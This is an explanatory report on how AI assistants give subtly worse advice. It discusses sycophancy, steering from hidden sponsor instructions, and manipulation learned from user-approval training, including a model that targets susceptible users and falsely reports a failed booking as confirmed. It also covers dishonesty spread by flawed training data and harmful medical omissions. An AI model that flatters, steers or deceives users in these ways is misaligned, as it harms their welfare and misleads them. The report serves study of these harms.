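# Subtly harmful advice from AI assistants

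## The scenario and its basic terms

An AI assistant gives subtly harmful advice when its recommendations are repeatedly a little worse for the user than the best it could have given, and the user does not notice. No single answer would alarm a careful reader, which separates this problem from the better-known one of dangerous or absurd answers. The concern is about general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which people consult about money, illness and family.

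A fictional woman starts asking one assistant for advice at thirty and continues for twenty years. When she asks where to put her savings, it names a fund that charges half a percentage point a year more than another fund holding exactly the same shares. When she asks about a sore knee, it suggests rest and a supplement, though exercises would have done more good. The dishwasher it picks for her works well but is somewhat overpriced. After she quarrels with her sister, it kindly assures her that she was in the right, and the two stay distant for months longer than they needed to. She would call all of this good advice. Most experiments in this field push a model hard in one direction and observe people for a single session, so a loss that builds slowly over years is inferred from them rather than observed.

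Her case is harmful because of four things that are not alarming on their own. The loss on each decision is too small to prompt a complaint or a second opinion. She gets almost no *ground-truth feedback*, which is reliable information after a decision about whether the advice was right. Even after bad advice, the fund rises in good years and the knee eventually stops hurting. She keeps coming back, so the losses add up, and her losses on the fund compound. The same assistant also answers millions of other people, and its bias can reach all of them. A slightly biased human adviser harms only his own clients, and other advisers probably have different biases. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), gives this difference in scale as one reason to measure even minor harms, since low-level harm to individuals may amount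 to large-scale harm to a society.

Outsiders have as much trouble seeing the pattern as she does. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that a reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual shift in someone's confidence or habits leaves no such clear record. If a user grows isolated while talking to an assistant, the assistant may be causing the isolation, responding to it, or both. Anyone who wants to measure the change also has to choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline, and an average over all users can hide a group that fared badly. The paper concludes from this that a sample of acceptable answers does not establish that a system is safe for sustained use. It also argues that a change in a user is not harm in itself, since people ask for advice in order to change something.

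Many people now ask AI assistants for advice. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 US adults in which 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them daily. One in five used them for medical advice, one in five for diet and fitness information, and one in ten for emotional support or advice. In a poll by the research organisation KFF, reported in WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 29% turned to AI at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024. Some of these people have no other adviser to compare with. In a late 2025 Gallup survey, summarised in HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), 27% of recent users said they had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not pay for one.

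Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that about 6% of the conversations sought personal advice, such as whether to take a job or leave a partner. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%, which is close to the fictional woman's list. All such figures count people who ask for advice. They don't measure *uptake*, the share of advice that users act on, or *reliance*, how far a user lets the assistant's advice determine the decision.

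### One bad recommendation, several explanations

Because the two funds hold the same shares, the more expensive one leaves her worse off whatever the market does. An option that is worse than an available alternative whatever happens is called a *dominated option*. The recommendation is therefore bad beyond dispute, which is rare in advice, but it is much less clear why the assistant made it.

- It may be an honest error. The model learned an out-of-date fee, or confused two funds with similar names.
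- It may be *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. She had mentioned that her father swore by that fund company, and the assistant went along with it.
- It may be *steered advice*, which some aim other than the user's interest pushes toward an option. Suppose the *operator*, the company that deploys the assistant and can give it instructions users do not see, earns a commission on the dearer fund and has told the assistant to favour it. A bank's chatbot that announces it recommends only the bank's own funds also gives steered advice, but openly. Where nobody tells the user, the assistant has a *hidden objective*: an aim it pursues in the conversation without her knowledge.
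- It may be *manipulation*, covert influence on her beliefs or choices in the service of a hidden objective. The assistant dwells on her fear of a crash, say, and presents the dearer fund as the safe one.

The sentence naming the fund can be identical whether the cause is honest error, sycophancy or steering. The difference is in the pattern of mistakes over many conversations. Honest errors should favour no particular option unless the model has learned a consistent mistake. Sycophancy follows what each user already believes, and steering favours the same option for everybody.

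Researchers draw these distinctions slightly differently. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason, and deception as the special case of deliberately causing false beliefs. They contrast both with rational persuasion, which has open goals and relies on evidence that survives scrutiny. In one condition of their experiments, they gave the model a covert goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Even without false statements, an assistant can steer a user by choosing which true ones to include. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy. According to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the classifier assessed whether Claude would push back, hold a position when challenged, praise ideas in proportion to their merit and speak frankly. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in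 9% of the guidance conversations. Because these criteria cover Claude's manner rather than the accuracy of its advice, a frank answer that recommends the wrong fund would pass.

None of these distinctions changes her *welfare loss*, which is the difference between how well off she ends up and how well off the best available advice would have left her. She loses the same half a percentage point a year whether the cause is a stale fee table or a commission deal. Intent does matter for blame and for the remedy. It also matters to Akbulut and colleagues because they hold that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, which they call process harm, as distinct from outcome harm. The law may not cover small losses. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as they describe it, prohibits manipulative techniques only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and one user's fund fee would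 probably not qualify.

Harm can also arise when nobody wants it. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell illustrate this in *TASRA* (2023) with a story about an email helper that drafts replies and privately explains to the user why each might be a good idea. The helper learns by treating each sent draft as positive feedback. Users feel supported when it describes their situation as socially tricky, so it drifts toward advising them to keep secrets and fear giving offence, though the company never designed it to. Years pass before anyone notices, and by then many users have become excessively distrustful. The story is fiction, but training a system on what users accept is a common engineering practice.

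Even accurate advice with no slant can leave someone with a worse decision. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) contains a mathematical model in which a person hears from the AI first and then chooses whether to look further. In everyday terms, imagine someone evenly torn over whether a cough is serious, who would have gone to a doctor and had a definite answer. The assistant tells her, correctly, that nine coughs like hers in ten are harmless. She stays at home, and one time in ten that is a mistake. The formal result is that wherever such a harmful signal exists, there is a series of ever more informative signals along which the quality of the decision first falls and then rises. (This measure leaves out the effort she saved by not looking further, so she might still think it a fair trade.)

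### Why she never finds out

Economists have studied this problem in car repair and medicine. In 1970, Phillip Nelson classified goods by what buyers know about them and when they know it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates the classes with petrol, which everyone knows, clothes, which a shopper can inspect before buying, and wine, which the buyer has to drink to judge. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the *credence good*, a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

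Car repair is the standard example, discussed by Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. A car breaks down and needs only an adjustment to the motor, but the garage replaces the engine, which is overtreatment. The owner can see that the car runs again, but not that a much cheaper job would have fixed it. Undertreatment is a cheap fix when the problem needed an expensive one, and overcharging is billing for work the garage never did. Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that the customer can typically judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary.

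The outcome alone does not show whether an expert was at fault. Winand Emons observes in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that a patient who has lost a healthy appendix does just as well as one who needed the operation, and that a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up.

Human experts do seem to take advantage of people who know less. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of having one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of doctors and their families. This is only suggestive, since doctors may avoid surgery for other reasons, but it fits a market where informed patients get less treatment.

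Much of the advice people ask an assistant for is hard to judge by its results. Returns on savings arrive decades later and depend partly on luck, many aches pass whatever one does, and nobody sees how a quarrel would have gone after different advice. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the advice was good. Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that nearly all people who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but one would expect this even if the advice were slightly poor.

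Users can check plenty of advice for themselves. They can judge a recipe, like a wine, by tasting the result. They can see whether code runs, although code that runs can still contain a security hole, so its security remains a credence good for anyone who cannot read it. A taxi ride is a classic credence good in this literature because a stranger in the city cannot tell whether the driver took the shortest way, but a passenger with a map on her phone can. Whether the user has an easy way to check therefore matters more than the topic. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with a piece of folk wisdom about such checks: ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The equivalent for an assistant is *checkable advice*, which comes in a form that lets the user find a flaw with less effort than working out the answer alone.

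The credence good explains why the user cannot see the loss, and the *principal-agent problem* concerns why an adviser's choices might diverge from her interest in the first place. Ross's *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973) defines an agency relationship as one in which an agent acts for, on behalf of, or as representative for a principal in some domain of decisions. (Barry Mitnick, working from political science, reached similar ideas independently that year, by his own account in *Papers on the Theory of Agency*.) In Ross's model, the agent chooses an act *a*, and the payoff *w*(*a*, *θ*) depends on that act and on a state of the world *θ*, which is determined by chance. The principal pays the agent a fee *f* that depends on the payoff. The agent picks the act that maximises his own expected utility, E[*G*(*f*)], and the principal sets the fee to maximise hers, E[*U*(*w* − *f*)], allowing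 for how he will respond. She cannot simply order the best act, because it is difficult for her to monitor which act he chose, and he may know more than she does about the state of the world.

Ross's principal can at least pay the agent by results. Someone who uses a chatbot for free or for a flat subscription can't, and paying by results would hardly work for a credence good, because the buyer has trouble judging its quality even after using it. The assistant may also have more than one principal, since the operator gives it instructions too.

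Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, add up what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, and a "residual loss", the money value of the welfare the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones best for her. Residual loss is the closest precursor of welfare loss as defined above. Monitoring matters for an assistant's user too, since if she verified every answer she might avoid the bad fund but use time worth more than the money she saved. Jensen and Meckling assume that the agent maximises his own utility, but an assistant's advice can differ from what is best for the user even if the assistant has no wishes of its own.

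*Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models customers who can return to the same expert or search for another, and finds that a larger share of honest experts can leave customers worse off. Customers become more willing to accept what experts tell them, which gives the remaining opportunistic experts more reason to cheat. This is a theoretical result about markets with many experts, but the part about trust applies fairly naturally to an assistant that is usually right.

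### Who first raised the worry

Concern about AI advisers seems to go back to work on "oracle" AI, a proposal to make a very capable system safe by letting it do nothing except answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the proposal in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), and Armstrong returned to it with a co-author in 2017. Such a system can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. These papers concerned systems far more powerful than a shopping assistant. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) extends this work by arguing that a system that can only talk gains influence over time, as its user stops second-guessing it. A check at launch may find that no single answer can do much harm, but the amount of harm an answer can do will change with later use.

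In 2023, Critch and Russell applied the concern to a consumer product, an email helper. In April 2024, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warned that assistants could steer users' behaviour, intentionally or unintentionally, in shifts too subtle to identify easily. It adds that users may adapt to the assistant until the usual measures of their well-being no longer mean much. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, published the same month, lists among harms to autonomy an AI that manipulates users into relying on it more and more for important decisions.

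*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) presents what its authors call the first longitudinal experimental evidence on sycophantic AI. People who talked with it about personal matters became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions and, over time, moved toward treating it as a source of advice comparable to friends and family. This is evidence of a gradual change in whom people turn to, but it doesn't show how much worse their decisions became.

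## Where slightly poor advice comes from

An assistant can recommend the wrong fund because of steering, sycophancy, honest error or flawed training data. The evidence on these four causes is uneven. Researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship fairly directly, though in simulated conversations. Much of what they know about training comes from small models or simulated users, so the claim that training causes slightly poor advice in commercial assistants is an inference.

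### Instructions from the operator

Operators can put instructions in a *system prompt*, a text that the model reads before every conversation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, used one to give 23 models a conflict of interest. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking site. The prompt listed a few airlines that paid the site a commission and suggested, but did not require, that the model favour them. A simulated user then asked for a flight, and the model could choose between a sponsored flight and a much cheaper one from an airline that paid no commission. The researchers drew the sponsors at random in every trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline could not explain the results.

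Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 50%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro (37%) and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus (28%) did so less, but still often enough to cost a regular traveller a significant amount of money.

The models' recommendations also depended on how wealthy the user seemed. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose job and circumstances suggested they were well off and to 49% of those who seemed poor. Letting the models reason before answering widened this gap, mainly by raising the rate for well-off users. A tester who poses as only one kind of customer could therefore misjudge how often the models steer users toward sponsored options.

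In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told the models the user's wealth and the commission rate, and fitted an equation to their choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* + *β*(*c*₀ − *c*₁)/*w* + *γrc*₁

Here *c*₀ is the price of the cheaper flight, *c*₁ the price of the sponsored one, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The middle term is negative because the sponsored flight costs more, so a model with a large *β* recommends that flight less often when the user can less easily afford the extra cost. A large *γ* means the model responds to how much the company earns. The remaining parameter, *α*, is a bias toward the sponsor that depends on neither. Most models had a moderate to high *α* and some sensitivity to the user's finances, but their sensitivity to the commission was inconsistent. That may be partly a ceiling effect, since a model that nearly always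 picks the sponsor has little room to pick it more often when the commission rises. Still, the results suggest that naming a sponsor is enough to produce much of the bias, even if the sponsor pays little.

Better instructions help some models. When the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less, though often still more than the instruction allowed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. Nobody seems to have a good explanation for this increase, but it is a reason to test an instruction before trusting it.

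The bias was subtler in another experiment, where the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the user and on whether it reasoned first. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but some models slanted the comparison. Sponsors were drawn at random, so an impartial assistant should describe the sponsored flight as better at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so about 95% of the time.

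Models also left out information. When they mentioned the sponsored flight, they hid its price about a fifth of the time and failed to disclose the sponsorship about two thirds of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never praised the sponsored flight above the one the user wanted and never hid a price, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. A fact-checker would have found almost no errors in these conversations.

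The last experiments used sponsors that the user did not need or would do better to avoid. The system prompt instructed the model to promote them only when necessary for the user's benefit. Every model solved the maths problem it was given, so the user did not need a study service, but Grok 4.1 Fast still advertised one in 47% of responses and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. GPT-5.1 never did. When a user in financial trouble asked for advice and the sponsors were payday lenders, which charge very high rates for short loans, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them at most 1% of the time and every other model tested at least 60% of the time. Recommending the lenders arguably violated even the operator's own instructions. The ranking of the models also changed between experiments, so an assistant that passes one test of sponsorship may well fail another.

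A second team, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), repeated the work with the original prompts in *Just Ask for a Table*. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and an unsponsored one on a comparable schedule cost $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, chose the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and two older OpenAI models chose it 53% of the time. The two OpenAI models also promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials.

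The replication at first produced badly wrong rates because of three technical slips that the original paper's description could not have prevented. In one, the model grading the answers ran out of space before giving a verdict, and the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%, when the original results implied roughly 65%. A claim that a chatbot resists sponsorship is therefore hard to assess without knowing how the graders reached their labels.

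These experiments show that a mild hidden instruction can bias advice in most models. However, nobody bought a ticket, the flights differed almost only in price, and the newest models in the original study date from late 2025. Separate experiments with instructed steering test whether people act on such advice. Answers unrelated to the sponsor may also get slightly worse. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting a model to serve ads lowered its performance by roughly 2% on certain benchmarks.

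### Advertising in today's assistants

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and its ads reach 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026). Over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns in the eight months or so since launch, but fewer were still active in early October, when an analyst's figure cited in AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* put the number at about 60,000. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the ad business reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion in under 200 days. Google has run ads on desktop in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, since May 2025. According to Maier and colleagues, these ads spread to eleven more countries at the end of that year.

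OpenAI promises to label ads clearly, keep them separate from the assistant's output and not let them influence its answers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. Ads appear only on the Free and Go plans, and the company says the Plus, Pro and Enterprise plans will stay ad-free, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026).

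If OpenAI keeps this promise, ChatGPT will show ordinary advertising, such as an ad for a fund company next to an answer about savings. Wu and colleagues tested a different arrangement, in which they put the sponsor's name in the instructions that shaped the answer. A travel site or a bank that builds its own assistant on another company's model can do the same, and OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT does not cover it.

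The promise has two weak points even for ChatGPT. Users can't check it, because they never see the answer they would have got without advertisers. The separation is also getting harder to see. AdExchanger reports that the ads went from a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top to a format with no real box and a label off to one side, although a spokesperson insists that people shouldn't have to guess what is an ad. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI is looking for "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers. In September it began testing business-sponsored agents with selected US advertisers, as Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reports. If users overlook the label on such an agent, it closely resembles the booking assistant in the experiments.

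### Training on what users like

Advice can diverge from the user's interest even without a sponsor. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually adjust it with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Some companies also use ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

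All of this measures how good an answer seems to the reader, which is weak evidence of a credence good's actual quality. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister approves of 80% of the answers that take her side and 60% of those that suggest she apologise. Training on her clicks will make the assistant take her side more often, even if an apology would have ended the quarrel within a week, because the data doesn't include how the quarrel went.

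*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) describes two controlled experiments in which people had only a few minutes per item to judge a model's answers about long reading passages and its computer programs. Training on human approval did not make the model better at either task, but it made its mistakes more convincing. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The model had learned, for instance, to pick out or invent supporting evidence, although nobody had instructed it to mislead anyone.

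Williams and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on the approval of simulated users. A booking assistant learned to claim that a booking had gone through when it had failed. More worryingly, when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so a tester who posed as a typical user would have seen only the good behaviour. Filtering the training data with another model helped in some cases, but in others it left manipulation that was harder to spot.

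In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become conspicuously flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users noticed the flattery because it was so heavy, and a milder form might have stayed in place.

### Whether flattery makes decisions worse

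*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, March 2026) provides the best-known evidence that sycophancy harms people. The 11 leading models it tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, so if people endorsed 40 actions out of 100, the models would endorse about 60. In the paper's experiments, participants discussed an interpersonal conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. These preferences are troubling for anyone who trains models on user approval, because the feedback rewards the harmful advice.

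In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found what looks like the opposite. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to split money between savings and a share fund, how much to give a stranger, or how much tax a fictional person owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided at once, some talked for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, and some with a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

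The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the participant already leaned toward, and it tended to agree and flatter in all 30 tasks. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings. Those who had leaned toward a higher number (more money to the stranger, say) ended 0.11 standard deviations lower than similar people who had no chat, and those who had leaned low ended 0.10 higher. Without a chat, the two groups were about one standard deviation apart; chatting narrowed that gap by about 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. It also slightly reduced errors in tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked beforehand to predict the outcome, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

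In one published transcript, for example, a participant was leaning toward signing up for more paid counting jobs. The chatbot agreed that this could raise her earnings, then warned that repetitive work tends to feel longer than people expect. Its tone supported her leaning, but she might not have thought of the warning. Someone who leans one way has probably already considered the arguments on that side, so she can learn more from a few opposing arguments than from many supporting ones.

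These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, mainly because the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering model with one that did not flatter, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary model with no model at all. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that sycophancy matters when they compared their own two chatbots. The more flattering one, which gave 77% supporting considerations, had almost no effect on average (it moved people 0.03 standard deviations closer together, which is indistinguishable from zero), so flattery cancelled most of the benefit of the advice. A more sycophantic adviser can therefore be worse than a less sycophantic one, while a mildly sycophantic adviser is still better than none.

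The subject matter also differs. A chatbot that helps with a tax calculation can supply facts the user lacks. In a family quarrel, it has only one side's account, and the user's self-image is at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves expect that sycophancy could do more harm in such personal domains. They observed choices in their study, most of them for real money, while Cheng and colleagues asked people what they felt and intended to do.

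The disagreement about what users want has a similar explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, but the chatbot they compared it with also flattered them. People may like some validation and dislike a lot of it. If so, companies that follow user preferences would make their chatbots moderately flattering. Consistent with this, all 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024.

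The experiment measured improvement over having no advice rather than welfare loss, so it doesn't show that subtly poor advice is harmless. A chatbot can be better than no advice and still give worse advice than it could have. The difference between the two chatbots roughly indicates how much flattery can reduce the benefit of advice. According to a footnote, the more flattering chatbot reduced errors by less than the ordinary one (though the difference was not always significant), yet it made people more certain of their decisions. People who feel more certain of somewhat worse choices have little reason to look for a second opinion.

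The study lasted about an hour per person, and the effect did not change noticeably between the first decision and the tenth. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved away from their leanings more than the others did, which is mildly reassuring about longer use. However, participants chose how often they used AI, so the frequent users may have already differed from the others in other ways.

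### Flawed training data

A model can also learn to give bad advice from bad examples. Training it on a narrow set of flawed answers, such as insecure computer code, can change how it behaves on other subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied whether dishonesty spreads this way. They further trained small open-weight models on faulty code, wrong mathematics or mistaken medical advice.

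To distinguish lies from mistakes, researchers questioned the model twice. They first asked a neutral question to establish its belief, then raised the same matter in a situation with some pressure to say otherwise. They counted a contradiction as dishonest. In one example, the model has information that investigators found harmful substances in a product, but when acting for the seller, it tells customers that the product is healthy.

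Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 55 on one measure of honesty after training on correct medical advice and 38 after training on mistaken medical advice. On a second test, its rate of deception was 22% after correct medical examples, 29% after subtly wrong ones and 34% after severely wrong ones. Subtle errors in the training data therefore had some effect, and they are the errors a company is most likely to miss.

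The team then mixed bad medical examples into an ordinary training set. When these made up 1% of the data, the honesty score of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, fell by 25% relative to the original model, while Llama's fell by 8%. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, even when the researchers raised the share to 20%, so a company that tested only for competence would have missed the drop in honesty.

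In a last experiment, the bad influence came from users. The researchers simulated a population in which some people held biased views, collected about 20,000 conversations, and trained the assistant on them with the users' feedback. They report that 10% biased users were enough to make the assistant significantly less honest. Williams and colleagues had run a similar experiment, but their model manipulated only the users who were open to it, whereas here a minority's feedback made the model less honest in general.

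These results call for some caution because, in the second test, the effect did not grow steadily with the share of bad data. Llama was slightly less deceptive with 5% bad examples than with none, and more deceptive at 30% than at 50%. Some of the test's categories are also tiny. Scores in one category move mostly in steps of about 6 percentage points, which suggests about sixteen test cases. Lying under pressure also differs from giving a slightly poor recommendation. The main finding that applies to advice is that a small amount of bad data can change a model's behaviour in areas nobody thought to check.

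Training data can also make advice worse in a more ordinary way. If much of the data about a fund came from the firm that sells it, the model may recommend that fund to everyone. Its errors would then look much like the result of sponsorship, even though no sponsor paid for them. An auditor who finds a consistent bias toward one company still has to establish where it came from.

### Errors and omissions

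Some poor advice comes only from the limits of the model. The most careful measurement of this comes from medicine. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) collected 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. They listed possible actions for each case, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, for a total of 4,249. Specialists then rated whether each action would do more good than harm, and how severe the harm would be if a doctor wrongly took it or wrongly left it out. These ratings make it possible to score what an answer fails to mention, which most tests ignore.

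The worst of the 31 models made at least one severely harmful error in 22% of cases, and the best in about 9%. Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up 77% of the severely harmful errors and 50% of all harmful errors. The structure of the task partly explains the 77% figure, because a system that picked actions at random would have made 64% of its severe errors by omission.

Mild errors, which are closer to the subject of this report, were far more common. Models made 104 to 254 of them per 100 cases, an average of about one to two and a half per answer. Such an answer would still be sensible on the whole, and a doctor or patient would probably find it so.

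These results don't mean that people should prefer no advice. A dummy system that only recommended reassurance caused severe harm in about 29% of cases, more than any of the models. Ten internal medicine physicians, working without AI on a subset of the cases, scored on safety about 10 percentage points below the best model and 19 points above the weakest. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the questions came from doctors, who describe a case more completely than most patients would.

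Omissions are especially worrying because they give the user nothing to check. A user can look up a drug that an assistant wrongly recommends, but she can't look up a blood test it fails to mention unless she already knows the test exists. Caution in the model does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Models that held back from doubtful recommendations also tended to leave out necessary ones (correlation −0.69), and the safest systems were moderately restrained.

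An omission alone doesn't show what caused it. The booking assistants that hid a price and the medical models that left out a test both omitted something the user needed. If an assistant leaves out fees mainly when it describes one company's funds, someone should investigate why.

Several causes can operate in one assistant at once, so the patterns below are those each cause would produce on its own. Tests for bias are meant to tell the causes apart.

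| Cause | Who gains | Direction of the errors | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator instructions and sponsorship | The operator and its sponsors | Toward the sponsor's option for everyone, sometimes more often for users who seem well off | Reading the system prompt; changing the sponsor and seeing whether the recommendation follows |
| Training on user approval | The operator, if pleased users return; the user only in the moment | Toward what each user already believes or wants; possibly strongest for a susceptible few | Asking the same question with the opposite leaning, or from the other side of a quarrel; comparing users' ratings with later outcomes |
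| Flawed training data | Usually nobody; sometimes whoever wrote the material | The same mistake for everyone who asks about the topic; possibly dishonesty on unrelated topics | Checking answers against current facts; inspecting the data; testing honesty before and after each round of training |
| Plain error and omission | Nobody | No consistent favourite; in medicine, the severe errors are mostly missing steps | Comparing answers with an expert's list of what a good answer must include |

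## Testing whether people follow and notice steered advice

A biased recommendation does not harm a user who ignores it. The sponsorship tests described above used simulated customers, so they measured what assistants recommend but not whether people follow the recommendations. In experiments with human participants, other researchers secretly told a model which option to favour, let people talk to it, and recorded what those people chose and whether they suspected anything.

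Participants largely followed the steering and seldom noticed it. It is less clear how much worse off the steering left them, mainly because few of these experiments can establish which option was best.

### What a sound test needs

To test whether an assistant could talk the fictional woman into the more expensive fund, and whether she would notice, a researcher first needs options with an indisputable ranking. Including a dominated option, like the more expensive fund, provides one. If the options were two novels, the experiment could show that the assistant changed her choice, but not that it changed it for the worse.

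People also choose badly without any help, so the researcher needs a comparison group. A group without advice shows whether people would be better off without the assistant. A group with honest advice shows how much the steering itself harmed them, which is closer to welfare loss as defined earlier. To test only whether steering changes people's choices, the researcher can randomly assign which option the assistant favours for each participant and compare the two groups' choices.

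Participants' choices should have real consequences, because someone who picks an imaginary fitness tracker loses nothing by agreeing with a chatbot and may agree just to finish the task.

Finally, experiments should measure separately whether people follow steered advice and whether they notice the steering. A person can recognize a sales pitch and buy anyway, or decline without having suspected anything. Researchers should ask whether a participant noticed only after she has chosen, since the question could make her suspicious. They should also ask her which option the assistant was pushing, because some people will suspect any chatbot. None of the experiments below meets all of these conditions.

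### How often people follow

The cleanest test of following comes from Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Each participant received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods. She decided once how much of it, *x*, to put into an index fund every period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. She then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and provider B charged 6 units and 3%. The fund paid out

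final value = (*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*) × *M*

where *β* is the fee per purchase, *α* is the share the provider takes at the end, and *M* depends only on how the index moved. *M* is the same for both providers, so it drops out of the comparison. Someone who invests 45 units per period gets 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 times *M* from provider A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 times *M* from provider B. For someone who invests all 100, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2, so B is better. The two providers are equal at an investment of about 66.7 units. Below that B is a dominated option, and above it A is. Few people will work this out in their heads, which leaves room for advice to help or hurt.

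Of the 300 investors who chose without advice, 63.7% picked the better provider. Another 600 first talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which was given the amount they had invested and what both providers charged. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to promote one provider, drawn at random, but gave it no advice on how to persuade anyone. When it promoted the better provider, 87.2% of investors chose that provider, 23.6 percentage points more than without advice. Only 34.4% chose the better provider when the chatbot promoted the worse one, a drop of 29.3 points from the group without advice. Investors most commonly sent the chatbot just one message.

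Steered advice misled even people who would have chosen well on their own. Among participants who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% picked the better provider without advice, but only 48.4% did so when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Some of them may have chosen well only because the better provider for this group also had the lower percentage fee, which is the number people tend to look at. Relying on that number misled participants who invested less. Only 28.1% of them chose well without advice, compared with 74.4% when the chatbot promoted the better provider. Anything that made people generally less willing to listen to the chatbot would therefore protect those who invested more but harm those who invested less.

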